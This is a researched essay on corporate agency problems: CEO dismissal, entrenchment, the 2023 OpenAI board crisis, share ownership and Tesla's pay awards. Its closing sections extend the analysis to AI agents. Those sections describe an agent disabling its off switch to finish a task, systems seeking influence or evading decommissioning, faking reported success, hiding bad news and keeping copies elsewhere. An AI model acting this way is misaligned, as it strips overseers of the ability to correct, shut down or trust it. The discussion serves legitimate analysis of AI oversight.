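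Jenter and Lewellen's figures include chief executives who quit on their own, so they do not measure how strict boards are. But shareholders may care mainly that a chief executive who no longer suits the company leaves, whoever makes the decision. By this measure, between 4.4 and 6.4 per cent of chief executives leave each year because of poor performance. That is well below the 13 per cent in Taylor's model without entrenchment, but the gap is much smaller than the one he started from. The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different companies and years.

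They also found that boards respond to the last three or four years of results and ignore older ones. This is hard to reconcile with the usual model, in which a chief executive's ability never changes and a board should weigh every year equally. Perhaps businesses change, and a manager who suited a company five years ago no longer does. Taylor's estimate comes from such a model, so it is better evidence that some entrenchment exists than of how much it costs.

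### Which directors act on bad results

The economist Michael Weisbach reported in 1988 that a chief executive was more likely to lose his job after poor results if outside directors dominated the board. On boards dominated by insiders, he found no connection between results and removal. One possible explanation is that inside directors work for the company, usually under the chief executive, and their careers tend to depend on his. Insiders might instead judge him on information that outsiders never see, but their decisions should still have had some connection with results, because bad news inside a company usually reaches its accounts eventually.

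Outside directors may still owe their seats to the chief executive. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, counted the directors who joined after the chief executive took office. The more of these directors a board had, the less the chief executive's job depended on performance. The chief executive's pay was also higher but not correspondingly more tied to performance, and the company invested more.

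Suppose a board of ten has eight independent directors, six of whom joined after the chief executive took office. The board is 80 per cent independent by the usual measure, but only 20 per cent if those six are not counted as independent. Coles and colleagues found that the second figure was a better indicator of how effectively a board monitors its chief executive.

This may explain why Lyman found that independence, as usually measured, makes little difference. He estimates that dismissing a chief executive is effectively only about 15 per cent more costly for boards with few independent directors than for boards with many. The evidence on co-opted directors also has a weakness. A successful chief executive stays longer, so more new directors join during his tenure, and a high share of co-opted directors may partly reflect his good record.

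### Recent departures and pressure from activists

Spencer Stuart's *2025 S&P 1500 CEO Transitions* (2026), a count by an executive recruitment firm, lists 168 new chief executives in 2025, up from 157 in 2024. The 2025 figure is about 11.2 per cent of the companies, close to the yearly average of 11.7 per cent in Jenter and Lewellen's sample.

In 2025, chief executive replacements shifted towards companies with better shareholder returns. Among S&P 500 companies in the top three-quarters by shareholder return, the share that replaced their chief executives rose from 7 per cent in 2024 to 12 per cent in 2025, according to The Conference Board's *CEO Departures Are Rising, Even at Strong-Performing Companies* (2025). In the bottom quarter, the share fell from 18 to 14 per cent, according to OAIMA's *Why CEO Turnover Is Rising in 2025* (2025), a trade association's summary of the same research.

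If we use turnover at the better-performing companies as the background rate in Jenter and Lewellen's formula, about 12 per cent of chief executives in the bottom quarter were removed for poor performance in 2024, but only about 2 per cent in 2025. This drop doesn't show that boards became more lenient, because most of it came from a rise in departures at the better-performing companies. The Conference Board attributes many of those departures to changes of strategy and long-planned successions. In the bottom quarter, which contains about 125 companies, turnover fell only from 18 to 14 per cent, or about five people. Chief executives are also getting older, and more than 11 per cent of those in the S&P 500 are between 65 and 69, up from 7 per cent in 2017, according to ESG Dive.

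All these figures count retirements along with dismissals, so they are a poor measure of how often boards forced someone out. In the earlier data, Jenter and Lewellen found that departures caused by poor performance rose sharply around campaigns by activist investors, who buy shares in a company and press it to change. They also rose when institutional investors sold their shares and when the company was caught in misconduct. Other departures did not rise at these times, and a smaller fall in performance was enough to end a chief executive's tenure. Activists may make boards more willing to dismiss a chief executive, but they may also pick companies whose boards were already losing patience.

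### The OpenAI board in November 2023

A board can fail to remove a chief executive even when it is willing and has full legal power to do so. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which owned and controlled the business that investors put money into. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so those investors could not vote out its directors. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he held no equity in the company.

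On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive at a virtual meeting. It said he had not been candid with the directors and that they had lost confidence in his ability to lead. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, describes for *Fortune* what followed. Greg Brockman, the board's chair, had not known of the other directors' plan and resigned in protest. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, which had invested 13 billion dollars, openly supported Altman. Hundreds of employees signed a letter asking the board to bring both men back, and most of the staff threatened to leave. Within five days Altman was chief executive again. Three of the directors, Tasha McCauley, Helen Toner and Ilya Sutskever, left the board.

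The law firm WilmerHale then reviewed the dismissal, conducting dozens of interviews and examining 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, trust between Altman and the directors had broken down. It said the board had "broad discretion" to dismiss him, but his conduct "did not mandate removal". The board had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development, or the company's finances or statements to investors. The summary does not explain why trust broke down. It reports that the directors did not realise the dismissal would destabilise the company, and that they gave Altman no chance to answer their concerns. The board, which had new members by then, unanimously endorsed Altman and Brockman, and both became directors again.

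The pressure Gerut describes came from people other than Altman. Brockman resigned, the staff threatened to leave, and Nadella spoke up. Altman may have encouraged them, and he had led the company they wanted to preserve, but he could not have forced any to act. Their support made him very hard to replace, much as Spielberg's threat to leave Warner had protected Steve Ross.

Some of them had a financial reason to act, whatever they thought of Altman's candour. Microsoft's 13 billion dollar investment would have been worth much less if the staff had left, and so would any employee's stake in the company. Suppose a new chief executive would raise a company's value by 5 per cent if the staff stayed, but the company would lose half its value if they left. Dismissing the old one then raises the company's expected value only if the chance that the staff leave is below one in eleven.

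It is unclear whether Altman's return counts as entrenchment. The investor with 13 billion dollars at stake wanted him back. The directors who dismissed him controlled the company, but their job was to serve the nonprofit's purpose, which might have required a decision that cost investors money. Unlike Stewart, who lost to the shareholders of Standard Oil of Indiana despite having the board's support, Altman returned after losing the board's support, with the help of investors and employees.

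OpenAI is also a single, unusual case. Few large companies have a nonprofit board or depend so heavily on staff who could easily find work elsewhere. The board also prepared badly. The dismissal might have lasted if the board had first heard Altman's side and explained its reasons to the staff and Microsoft.

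## Whether giving managers shares solves the problem

Shareholders who find it hard to dismiss a manager can give him shares, so that he bears more of the cost of his own mistakes. But shares usually carry votes, so giving him more shares also makes him harder to remove. Morck, Shleifer and Vishny (1988), in *Management Ownership and Market Valuation*, cite a 1979 report that no hostile bidder had ever acquired a company whose directors and officers owned more than 30 per cent of its shares.

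In Jensen and Meckling's model, a founder who owns a fraction *α* of the company takes 100/*α*² in perquisites if nobody can stop him. Suppose shareholders will dismiss any manager who takes more than 150, but cannot once he has 30 per cent of the votes.

| Manager's stake | Can shareholders remove him? | Perquisites he takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Yes | 150 |
| 30% | No | 1,111 |
| 50% | No | 400 |
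| 80% | No | 156 |

Once the manager is safe from dismissal, owning more shares leads him to take less, but even with 80 per cent he takes slightly more than he did with 5 per cent, when he could still be dismissed. The example overstates how well the threat of dismissal works, because shareholders can seldom see what a manager takes. His own stake also discourages waste that they never discover.

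### How little chief executives had at stake

Jensen and Murphy's *Performance Pay and Top-Management Incentives* (1990) estimated that a chief executive's wealth changed by 3.25 dollars for every 1,000-dollar change in shareholders' wealth, counting pay, options, shares and the risk of dismissal. At that rate, a chief executive who spent 10 million dollars of the company's money on a useless jet would lose about 32,500 dollars. Most of the incentive came from owning shares, yet most chief executives held a trivial fraction of their company, and that fraction had declined over fifty years. Their companion article, *CEO Incentives* (1990), reported that executives' total pay varied no more than that of hourly and salaried employees.

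As Stulz explains, they blamed politics because they thought public disapproval of very large rewards had stopped boards from paying well for exceptional results. Bebchuk and Fried later treated the same disapproval as shareholders' main protection against overpaid managers.

Shares could still be a large part of a manager's income. Demsetz cites a study of fifty of the largest manufacturers between 1940 and 1963, in which the top executive's income from shares averaged more than four times his salary after tax. But such incentives, like the shareholdings Demsetz measured himself, discourage disasters much more than buying useless jets.

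Few managers could afford a stake large enough to solve the problem. Ten per cent of a company worth 100 billion dollars costs 10 billion, and a manager who put his whole fortune into the company might become too cautious. A company can increase its managers' percentage stake by borrowing. If the company is worth 1 billion dollars and its managers invest 20 million, they own 2 per cent. If it then borrows 800 million to buy out other shareholders, the remaining shares are worth 200 million and the managers own 10 per cent. Leveraged buyouts, in which investors buy a company mostly with borrowed money, work partly in this way, but the debt makes bankruptcy more likely.

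### Pay in shares and options since 1990

Companies granted far more stock options in the 1990s. Brian Hall and Jeffrey Liebman estimated a much stronger link between chief executives' wealth and share prices than Jensen and Murphy had, and the link came mainly from the executives' shares and options. After accounting rules in the mid-2000s made companies count options as an expense, many moved towards granting shares, often tied to performance targets.

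An option differs from a share when the share price falls. Suppose a manager has the right to buy shares at 50 dollars and the price has fallen to 30. His options pay nothing at 30 and would pay nothing at 20, but he gains if a gamble takes the price above 50. Options can therefore encourage a cautious manager to take risks, including bad ones. They also carry no votes until he uses them to buy shares.

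Pay that depends on the share price rewards managers for raising it by any means. A chief executive about to sell $20 million of shares gains $1 million by keeping the price 5 per cent too high until he has sold. Jensen, Murphy and Wruck argue that managers who manipulate earnings to meet analysts' forecasts damage their companies. Jensen came to think that overpriced shares were themselves dangerous, because managers may destroy value to keep the price up.

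*Performance for pay?* compares chief executives' pay, adjusted for industry and company size, with later share returns. Companies in the top tenth by pay returned about 9 per cent less than expected over the next three years, and the shortfall was greater where incentive pay was higher. The incentives did not necessarily cause the shortfall, since boards may pay most when a company's shares are already overpriced or when its chief executive is overconfident.

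### Company value and the size of the stake

If larger stakes first improve a manager's incentives and then entrench him, a company's value should rise and later fall as his stake grows. Morck and colleagues looked for this pattern in 371 of the Fortune 500, a list of large American industrial companies, using 1980 data. They measured the combined stake of all the directors, who usually include the top managers. That stake averaged 10.6 per cent, but it was below 3.5 per cent in half of the companies.

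They then related these stakes to Tobin's Q, allowing for industry, size, debt, research and advertising. They fitted a separate straight line for each of three ranges of ownership, with breaks at 5 and 25 per cent.

| Directors' combined stake | Change in Q per extra percentage point | Q compared with a negligible stake |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5% | +0.062 | 0.31 higher at 5% |
| 5–25% | −0.016 | About the same at 25% |
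| Above 25% | +0.008 | About 0.19 higher at 50% |

The average Q was 0.85, so these differences are large. Morck and colleagues suggested that owning more shares improves managers' incentives at every level, but that between 5 and 25 per cent it also makes them harder to remove, and this effect outweighs the better incentives. Managers who own more than 25 per cent are already about as hard to remove as they can be, so additional shares only improve their incentives.

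Votes alone cannot explain the fall in Q, because a holder of 5 or 10 per cent usually cannot win a contested election. Managers with larger stakes may also be founders or have served longer, which could be part of the explanation. Among older companies, those run by a member of the founding family had a lower Q. But Q also rose and then fell as the other directors' stakes grew, in the same way as with the stakes of the top two officers, even though most of those directors had no executive job to protect.

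The recovery above 25 per cent is the weakest part of the result. Only 52 companies were in that range, and the recovery appeared only after Morck and colleagues allowed for industry and other differences. They chose the breaks at 5 and 25 per cent partly because these fitted the data best. When they used profits instead of Q, only the rise up to 5 per cent was statistically significant.

McConnell and Servaes (1990), in *Additional Evidence on Equity Ownership and Corporate Value*, used larger samples, of 1,173 companies in 1976 and 1,093 in 1986. They fitted a smooth curve, where *x* is the fraction that insiders own:

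Q = *a* + *bx* − *cx*²

Such a curve peaks at *x* = *b*/(2*c*). For 1976 they estimated *b* at 1.2145 and *c* at 1.2304, which puts the peak at 49.4 per cent, and for 1986 the peak was at 37.6 per cent. When they used the same three ranges as Morck and colleagues, they again found a rise up to 5 per cent but no fall between 5 and 25 per cent, even among the larger half of their companies. The evidence for the early rise is therefore stronger than the evidence for the fall, and nobody can say with much confidence how large a manager's stake must be before it starts to do harm.

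### Stakes chosen to suit the company

All these comparisons assume that the stake affects the value of the company. Demsetz had argued that owners choose whatever arrangement suits their business, and *The Structure of Corporate Ownership* (Demsetz and Lehn, 1985) tested this on 511 American companies. Ownership varied with a company's size, how unstable its profits were and whether it was regulated, but had no significant relation to profits.

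Miwa and Ramseyer (2001), in *Does Ownership Matter?*, explain why the theory predicts this result. If every company already has the ownership that suits it, comparing companies' profits will show no effect of ownership, even if a badly chosen stake would do great harm. Morck and colleagues instead pointed to Demsetz and Lehn's method, which counted all large shareholders, not just directors, and looked for a straight-line relation. A straight line can miss a rise followed by a fall, and when Morck and colleagues fitted one to their own data on profits, they found no relation either.

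Demsetz and Villalonga (2001) complained that Morck and colleagues had ignored the problem of chosen stakes altogether. This is a little harsh, since Morck and colleagues did control for several factors that might affect both ownership and value. But researchers cannot observe everything that matters to the owners who set the stakes.

Himmelberg, Hubbard and Palia (1999), in *Understanding the determinants of managerial ownership*, give the example of two companies that differ only in how well the owners can watch the manager. The first company's owners can watch him closely. They give him 2 per cent of the shares, and the company's Q is 1.3. The second company's owners cannot, so they give their manager 10 per cent, and its Q is 1.2 instead of the 1.0 it would have been with a 2 per cent stake. Someone who compares the two companies will conclude that the larger stake lowers Q by 0.1, when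 it raised the second company's Q by 0.2.

The error can also go the other way. A company with valuable patents and brands may give its managers more shares because such assets are hard to monitor. The same assets raise its Q, so larger stakes will seem to raise value even if they have no effect.

Himmelberg and colleagues followed a random sample of 600 companies from 1982, though only 330 were left by 1992. When they compared each company with itself over time, they could not conclude that changes in managers' stakes affected its value. But most stakes change little from year to year, so this method can easily miss a real effect. Using another method, they found some evidence that managers' shares improve performance, but they called it tentative.

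Contrary to earlier studies, Fabisik, Fahlenbrach and colleagues (2018) found in *Why are Firms with More Managerial Ownership Worth Less?* that companies were generally worth less when managers owned more. They used more than 50,000 yearly observations from 1988 to 2015. The exception was larger companies, like those in the earlier studies, whose value rose at first as managers' stakes grew.

Fabisik and colleagues think the explanation lies in what happens after a company goes public. Managers then own more shares than they want to keep, but can sell easily only if many investors trade them. Successful companies attract that trading, so their managers sell, while managers of disappointing companies are stuck with large stakes. To test this, the researchers used two reforms that made some shares cheaper to trade: one on the Nasdaq exchange in the late 1990s, and a switch to quoting prices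 in cents instead of fractions. Managers' stakes fell more at the companies whose shares benefited most.

A small stake may therefore be a result of success, which makes the curves poor guidance for a board deciding whether to give its chief executive another 3 per cent of the shares. Shares may still affect how managers behave.

### Votes without matching ownership

Dual-class shares, which give some holders more votes per share than others, can entrench a manager without improving his incentives. Suppose a company has 100 shares, and the founder's 10 carry ten votes each while the other 90 carry one. He has 100 of the 190 votes, or 53 per cent, but loses only 10 cents of each dollar the company wastes. Morck and colleagues cite a 1985 study in which the top managers of 45 large dual-class companies held a median of 56.9 per cent of the votes and 24 per cent of the claim on profits.

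Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010) studied companies with two classes of shares and found that they were worth more when insiders had a larger claim on profits, and less when insiders had more of the votes. This is what one would expect if a claim on profits gives managers a reason to raise the company's value, while votes protect them from being removed. But founders choose how many votes to keep, so the votes may not have caused the lower values.

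The effect of extra votes seems to change as a company ages. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found that when dual-class companies went public, they were worth more than similar companies with one class of shares, but on average the advantage disappeared within about six to nine years. One likely reason is that founders sell their low-vote shares and keep their high-vote shares, so their claim on profits shrinks faster than their voting power. Another is that investors let a founder keep control when they admire him most, and later admire him less.

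These findings resemble those on staggered boards, which seemed to help young companies more than mature ones. Some companies address this with a sunset clause, which turns the shares with extra votes into ordinary ones after a set number of years. In 2018 Robert Jackson, then a commissioner at the SEC, reported that seven or more years after going public, companies without such a clause were worth substantially less than those with one.

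### Tesla's awards to Elon Musk

In 2018 Tesla granted its chief executive, Elon Musk, options in twelve parts on shares equal to about 12 per cent of the company. To earn them all, he had to raise Tesla's market value to 650 billion dollars, in steps of 50 billion, and meet targets for revenue or profit. He did both, and the award was worth up to about 56 billion dollars.

Musk already owned about 22 per cent of Tesla, so each rise of 50 billion dollars in Tesla's market value made him about 11 billion richer even without the award. A shareholder with nine shares sued, and in January 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery cancelled the award. The judge found that Musk had dominated the negotiations, that several directors were too close to him to bargain properly, and that Tesla had not told shareholders enough about this before they voted. Shareholders approved the award again that June, but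 the judge refused to restore it. The Delaware Supreme Court restored it in December 2025 and awarded one dollar in damages. It held that cancellation was too severe a remedy because it would have left Musk with nothing for the work he had done.

By then Musk had sold many shares and held roughly 13 per cent of the votes. In January 2024 he said that he wanted about 25 per cent, and would otherwise prefer to build some products outside Tesla. He later told investors that he wanted enough votes to have a strong influence, but few enough that they could still dismiss him if he went insane.

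In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved a new award for Musk of up to about 424 million shares, again around 12 per cent of the company, with more than 75 per cent of the votes cast in favour. To earn all of them, Musk has to raise Tesla's market value to 8.5 trillion dollars and meet a series of operating targets. The shares would then be worth about 1 trillion dollars.

Musk already owns 13 per cent of Tesla and gains about 130 billion dollars from each extra trillion of market value, so it is hard to believe that he needed a stronger incentive to raise the share price. The directors had a better argument, that he might otherwise give his attention to the other companies he runs. But that possibility gives him bargaining power because he is hard to replace, and the award gives him votes that will make him even harder to replace. A shareholder with nine shares could not bring a similar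 case now, because Tesla has adopted a 3 per cent ownership threshold for such suits in Texas.

### Organisations with no owners

A nonprofit has no shares to give its managers, but its trustees can still reward and dismiss them. James Brickley and Lawrence Van Horn found that chief executives of American nonprofit hospitals earned more when the hospital did well financially and were more likely to leave when it did badly. They found no sign that trustees rewarded chief executives for charitable work.

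Mark Duggan studied what hospitals did when California began to pay them more for treating poor patients. Private nonprofit hospitals pursued the money as keenly as for-profit hospitals did. The nonprofits mostly added it to their financial investments instead of spending it on better care for the poor. John Core, Wayne Guay and Rodrigo Verdi found that nonprofits with unusually large endowments also paid their chief executives more. Managers without owners seem to keep spare cash much as Jensen expected company managers to, although nonprofit hospitals have a better reason to save than companies do, because they cannot sell shares in a bad year.

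Some large businesses also have no ultimate owner. In Denmark, the brewer Carlsberg and the drug company Novo Nordisk are controlled by foundations, which have a charter and a board but no shareholders. Steen Thomsen and colleagues found that Danish companies owned by foundations lasted longer than others, borrowed less and replaced their managers less often. Earlier research found that those listed on the Copenhagen stock exchange performed at least as well as other listed companies. This is probably partly because founders leave mainly healthy businesses to foundations, but the record is still hard to reconcile with the idea that managers ruin a company unless someone with a personal fortune at stake watches them.

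Henry Hansmann and Thomsen found that these companies did better when the foundation's board was more separate from the company's managers. A separate board can also act forcefully. In 2025, after Novo Nordisk's shares fell sharply, the company replaced its chief executive. Its foundation, which has about 28 per cent of the shares but 77 per cent of the votes, then demanded faster changes to the company's board than the directors would accept, and the chairman and the six other independent directors left. The new chairman was Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the foundation and had run Novo Nordisk for sixteen years.

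## Arguments on whether an AI agent that owns nothing stays low-power

Guardians, accountants and the boards of Danish foundations control far more property than they own, and few of them take it for themselves. An AI agent may seem even safer, because it cannot own anything. According to *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), the leading summary of American agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. Whatever the program buys therefore belongs to a person or a company.

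### The case for expecting little trouble

Much of the trouble with managers arises because they want things for themselves, such as pay, status, comfortable offices and a secure job. An AI agent need not want any of these. An owner can also check it in ways that no chief executive would tolerate. She can test it on a thousand practice tasks, record its every action, and run two copies on the same job and compare the results. If dissatisfied, she can switch it off and install another without paying severance. Jensen and Meckling expected agency costs to be small where owners can easily judge performance and cheaply find a replacement, and a good deal of AI work meets both conditions.

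The economist Robin Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, gave this hope some theoretical support. He was answering Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who feared that capable AI systems could gradually take control from people. Hanson wrote that economists had studied agents for decades without finding that cleverer ones cause more trouble, other things being equal. Their models usually assume agents who reason perfectly, and even these agents typically gain only modest rents.

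An example shows where such rents come from. An owner hires an agent for a project that brings in 200 if it succeeds. It succeeds 80 per cent of the time if he works hard and 40 per cent if he does not, and he needs 10 to compensate him for the effort of working hard. The owner can see only whether the project succeeds, so she offers a bonus for success. A bonus of 25 is just enough to make him work hard, because doing so raises his average bonus from 10 to 20, an increase equal to the compensation he needs. He receives 20 on average, and the 10 left after compensating him for his effort is his rent. The owner keeps 140 on average, compared with 80 if she offers no bonus.

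This agent reasons perfectly, yet his rent is only 10. He gets it partly because he owns nothing. If he had 10, the owner could charge him 10 in advance for the job, leaving him no rent.

Hanson thought it plausible that rents and losses grow roughly in line with the value of the work. If AI agents make the owner's project ten times as valuable and everything else grows in proportion, she keeps 1,400 and the agents get 100, so she is far better off even though she loses more to her agents than before.

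Hanson also asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs advisers to manage the kingdom. Although the child understands much less than the advisers do, Hanson suspected that the child would do better with abler ones. He thought that anyone who considers AI agents a radically different case should have to explain why.

His list of what makes agents hard to manage has mixed implications for AI. Agents cause more trouble when they are unique, so AI systems should cause less because they are easy to copy. But agents also cause more trouble when they can hide what they know and do or easily coordinate with one another, and copies of one AI system may be better at both than any group of managers.

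### Power without title

Managers have drawn very little of their power from legal ownership. The managers of the Pennsylvania Railroad, for example, owned almost none of the company but still chose their own successors.

Preventing an AI agent from owning property closes one route to power. Hanson accepted that AI systems that earn an income could save it and eventually own most of the world's capital, depending on the rules about property. A system that cannot own anything cannot do this. But it can still use the passwords, bank accounts and computers that its owner has lent it, and a manager's working control consists of access to such things.

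An agent may also have a reason to hold on to money, computing power and continued operation, because they help with almost any goal. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A goal here just means an outcome that the agent's behaviour tends to bring about.

Suppose an agent has a month-long task. It has a 95 per cent chance of finishing if it keeps running, but a 10 per cent chance that someone will switch it off first, so its overall chance of success is 85.5 per cent. Disabling its off switch would raise that by 9.5 percentage points. An agent that values only finishing its task therefore has a reason to disable the switch, even if it doesn't value survival or power for their own sake.

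Developers can train the agent to treat disobedience as a penalty. If a finished task counts for 100, a penalty of 10 is enough to keep the agent from touching the switch. But if a much larger task counts for 10,000, the penalty has to be more than 950. An agent could therefore follow its instructions in small jobs but not in large ones. The argument is also weak for short jobs. If the chance of a shutdown is one in a thousand, preventing it raises the agent's chance of finishing by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

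In Christiano's scenario, which Hanson quotes at length, such behaviour might spread because developers keep the AI systems that score well on some test. A system that seeks influence for its own sake would score well on almost any test, because doing well is how it gets more influence. Developers could therefore select such systems without meaning to. Christiano compares these systems to corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. The systems behave usefully for a long time. Then, perhaps during some wider crisis, an automated company absconds with the money, or an automated police force seizes resources to prevent its own decommissioning. If many systems fail together, people may be unable to recover control.

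Christiano has said that AI agents need not collect unusually large rents to gain influence. Suppose owners receive 90 of every 100 in income and spend 80 of it, while AI agents receive 10 and save it all. Each group then saves 10 a year, so half of all new wealth goes to the agents even though they get only a tenth of the income. The owners still get richer, but their share of influence over the future shrinks.

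This example assumes that the agents can keep what they save. Without legal title they cannot safely keep money, which supports the hope that owning nothing will keep them low-power. They might instead keep copies of themselves on other computers, or the loyalty of people who depend on them. These are less convenient than a bank account, and owners who look for them may be able to take them away.

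### Whether the economists' models apply

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, answered the example of the child monarch with two real cases in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (2019). Richard III, the "protector" of Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. The ten-year-old king Athitayawong of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, lost his throne to his chief administrator after 36 days. Armstrong argued that business agents behave better because strong institutions punish them when they go too far. Hanson's conclusion therefore depends on whether institutions or rivals can restrain AI agents too.

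Readers of Armstrong's post objected that he had picked the monarchs who came to a bad end. If advisers depose adult rulers as often as children, the gap in ability between ruler and adviser may not matter much. This is a fair criticism of the examples as evidence about ability, but it does not affect the point about enforcement, because any contract Richard III had with his nephew did little to restrain him.

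Another reader pointed out that Hanson's argument is about the average agent, while Christiano's is about the worst one. If each of 10,000 AI agents independently has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 63 per cent. Average rents could stay low for years before such a catastrophe.

The models also leave out much of what people fear about AI. Economists have very rarely modelled a principal who reasons less well than the agent. When a model includes someone who makes mistakes, that person is usually the weaker party to a contract designed by a company, such as a customer who misjudges a loan. Nearly all the models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, even if she cannot see which one he chooses.

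In the bonus example, the agent could only work hard or take it easy. Suppose he discovers that he can fake a success for an effort of 1. He then collects 25 every time and gains 24, instead of 10 for honest work. The project still succeeds 40 per cent of the time by luck, so the owner gets 80, pays out 25 and keeps 55. She would have done better to offer no bonus. The agent's perfect reasoning about the two options she knew of did her little harm. He did much more harm by finding a third option she had not thought of, and an abler agent is more likely to find one.

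Agency rents also measure only what an agent gets, not what he later does with it. A steward could save his rents for years and then hire soldiers to seize the estate, and the models would include only the savings.

Hanson replied that people can object to any theory by pointing out that its assumptions may be wrong. Real principals are often unaware of what their agents can do, so economists would have had good reason to add this unawareness to their models if models without it had failed to explain real agency problems. He also said he had claimed only that those who expect a radical difference need to give an argument for it, not that the literature proves rents will be low.

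Christiano's side has partly met that demand by giving reasons why AI agents might differ from human ones. A theory that leaves out more capable agents with unknown options is also weak evidence about them. But these reasons do not show that rents will be high or that AI agents will use those rents to take control. Hanson's answer is stronger for ordinary business, where people have long experience of being deceived, than for agents whose abilities nobody has yet had to manage.

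Another defence is that people would stop using AI agents they could not hold to their instructions. This works for failures that show up early, before they do much harm, such as an agent that keeps overspending, but it gives little protection against an agent that behaves well until its owner can no longer do without it.

### How managers' methods carry over to AI

Some of the ways managers gain from their position, or keep it, depend on self-interest. Others can arise from the work itself, so they could also occur with an AI agent that has no self-interest.

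An AI agent has no use for perquisites such as thick carpets, but it may still overspend on computing. Suppose each extra hour of computing costs the owner 10 dollars and improves the agent's chance of success by less than the hour before. Like a founder who has sold all his shares, the agent bears none of the cost, so if it counts only success, it will keep using more hours until they stop helping. A fixed budget prevents most of this waste.

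An AI agent, unlike Marris's managers, may expand a business simply because its instructions reward size. Baumol's manager had to keep profit above a minimum, but an agent told to raise sales, with no mention of profit, has no such limit. Kolt quotes Russell's warning that AI systems often push whatever their instructions leave out to an extreme. Such growth comes from the task, so it is much less likely for a task with a definite end, such as filing a tax return.

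An AI agent does not get tired or dread a meeting with the union, so it has less reason than a human manager to seek a quiet life. But if its training rewarded it for pleasing people, it may hold back bad news or declare a job finished too soon, even without any self-interest. This behavior would make the agent a poor worker but would add little to its power.

Manager-specific investment applies more easily to AI agents. An agent that writes a company's software for two years may become as hard to replace as Shleifer and Vishny's secretary, simply by working in the way that is quickest for it. Another copy of the agent could take over, so the company depends on the model and its supplier rather than on one running copy. The supplier can then raise its price by almost as much as the company would lose by switching. The supplier collects this rent, but the agent still becomes harder to remove.

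The owner of an AI agent will depend on it for information, as a board depends on its chief executive. The agent can take thousands of actions while she reads about one. Its speed and skill give it this informational advantage whatever its motives. The agent would need a reason to mislead her before it exploited the advantage deliberately, but a badly chosen target can give it one. For example, an agent scored on reported sales does better if nobody checks the reports.

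Sam Altman returned to OpenAI because investors and employees had their own reasons for wanting him back. An AI agent could gain allies without seeking them, such as customers who are used to it and a supplier that wants the revenue. Other AI agents could also be allies, since copies that share a goal may help one another even if none of them cares about its own survival. But an agent would set out to recruit supporters only if it had a goal that its removal would frustrate.

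Switching off an AI agent costs little, but a company that has dismissed the people who used to do its work may have to stop operating for a while. If the stoppage costs 5 million dollars and a better agent would save 1 million a year for three years, the company will keep the agent it has. The personal reluctance that Taylor found in directors should matter less when the agent is software. The agent might also resist removal, as some AI systems have done in tests, but removing it can be expensive even if it cooperates fully.

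Rival AI systems should be the owner's greatest advantage, since she can try a dozen of them on her own work before choosing one. They may be less useful for monitoring the agent she chooses. In Fama's account, ambitious subordinates have a reason to expose a failing superior, but an agent without ambition has no such reason. AI agents may also share the same faults. Three independent checkers that each miss 20 per cent of errors would together miss only 0.8 per cent, but three copies that miss the same errors would still miss 20 per cent.

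### Why the usual legal remedies may not work

Kolt argues that the law's existing remedies for unfaithful agents suit people better than AI. Bonuses and fines work on people because people care about money. An AI agent pursues whatever its training and instructions lead it to pursue, which may have nothing to do with money. Developers could perhaps make it care about its own resources, but Kolt cites Matthew Oliver's objection that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Incentives also don't help when an agent fails because it can't do the job.

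Monitoring has limits too. People are slow, and an owner often hires an agent because she lacks the skill to do the work herself, so she may not recognise bad work. An AI agent may also act in ways that nobody expected. Kolt quotes three law professors on the "basic tautological challenge" of asking people to supervise systems that are meant to outperform them. Other AI systems could supervise faster, but they may share the agent's faults.

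Kolt also explains how an agent with no self-interest can be disloyal. Companies build AI agents for profit, and an agent might use a customer's confidential information to produce advertising or train new models. The agent would own and gain nothing, but it would be serving someone other than the customer. An owner who looks only for self-interest in the agent could miss this.

A user's instructions can also leave unclear what the agent is allowed to do. Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn 100,000 dollars into a million on a retail website within a few months, without specifying what it may sell, to whom or by what methods. Some researchers want agents to be uncertain about what their users want, so that the agents ask before doing anything doubtful. This would make them safer, but each question takes up some of the time the user hoped to save.

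The agent may also pass work on to other agents. Under the common law, an agent can generally appoint a subagent only if the principal has agreed, or in an emergency when the agent cannot reach the principal. An AI agent can create subagents in seconds, and the owner may know even less about them than about the agent she chose. Kolt wants the law to make AI agents easier to observe and to settle who is liable for the harm they cause. He also wants the agents to consider society's interests as well as those of their users.

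### Companies that AI systems would run

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose making AI agents accountable by letting companies run by the agents hold property. This is the opposite of hoping that AI agents will stay harmless if they own nothing. Each company, which the paper calls an algorithmic corporation or A-corp, could also sign contracts, and sue and be sued, in its own name. Identifiable people would own it, but AI systems would make its decisions.

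The owner would give a digital key to an AI manager, which could then act for the A-corp. The manager could give other AI systems limited permissions, such as permission to spend up to 100 dollars or read a file without changing it. Each action would carry a digital signature that anyone could check against a public register. The A-corp would be responsible for everything done with its key, even by a subagent. Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require AI agents to use A-corps when they deal with the public.

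One argument for letting AI agents own property is that a court cannot punish an agent that has nothing to lose. Suppose an AI manager could gain 200,000 dollars for its A-corp by breaking the law, with an even chance that a court will order the A-corp to pay 3 million. If the A-corp holds 1 million dollars, it would lose 500,000 on average, which is more than the gain. If it holds only 100,000, it would lose 50,000 on average, so breaking the law is profitable. Similarly, the agent in the bonus example earned his rent because the owner had nothing to take from him.

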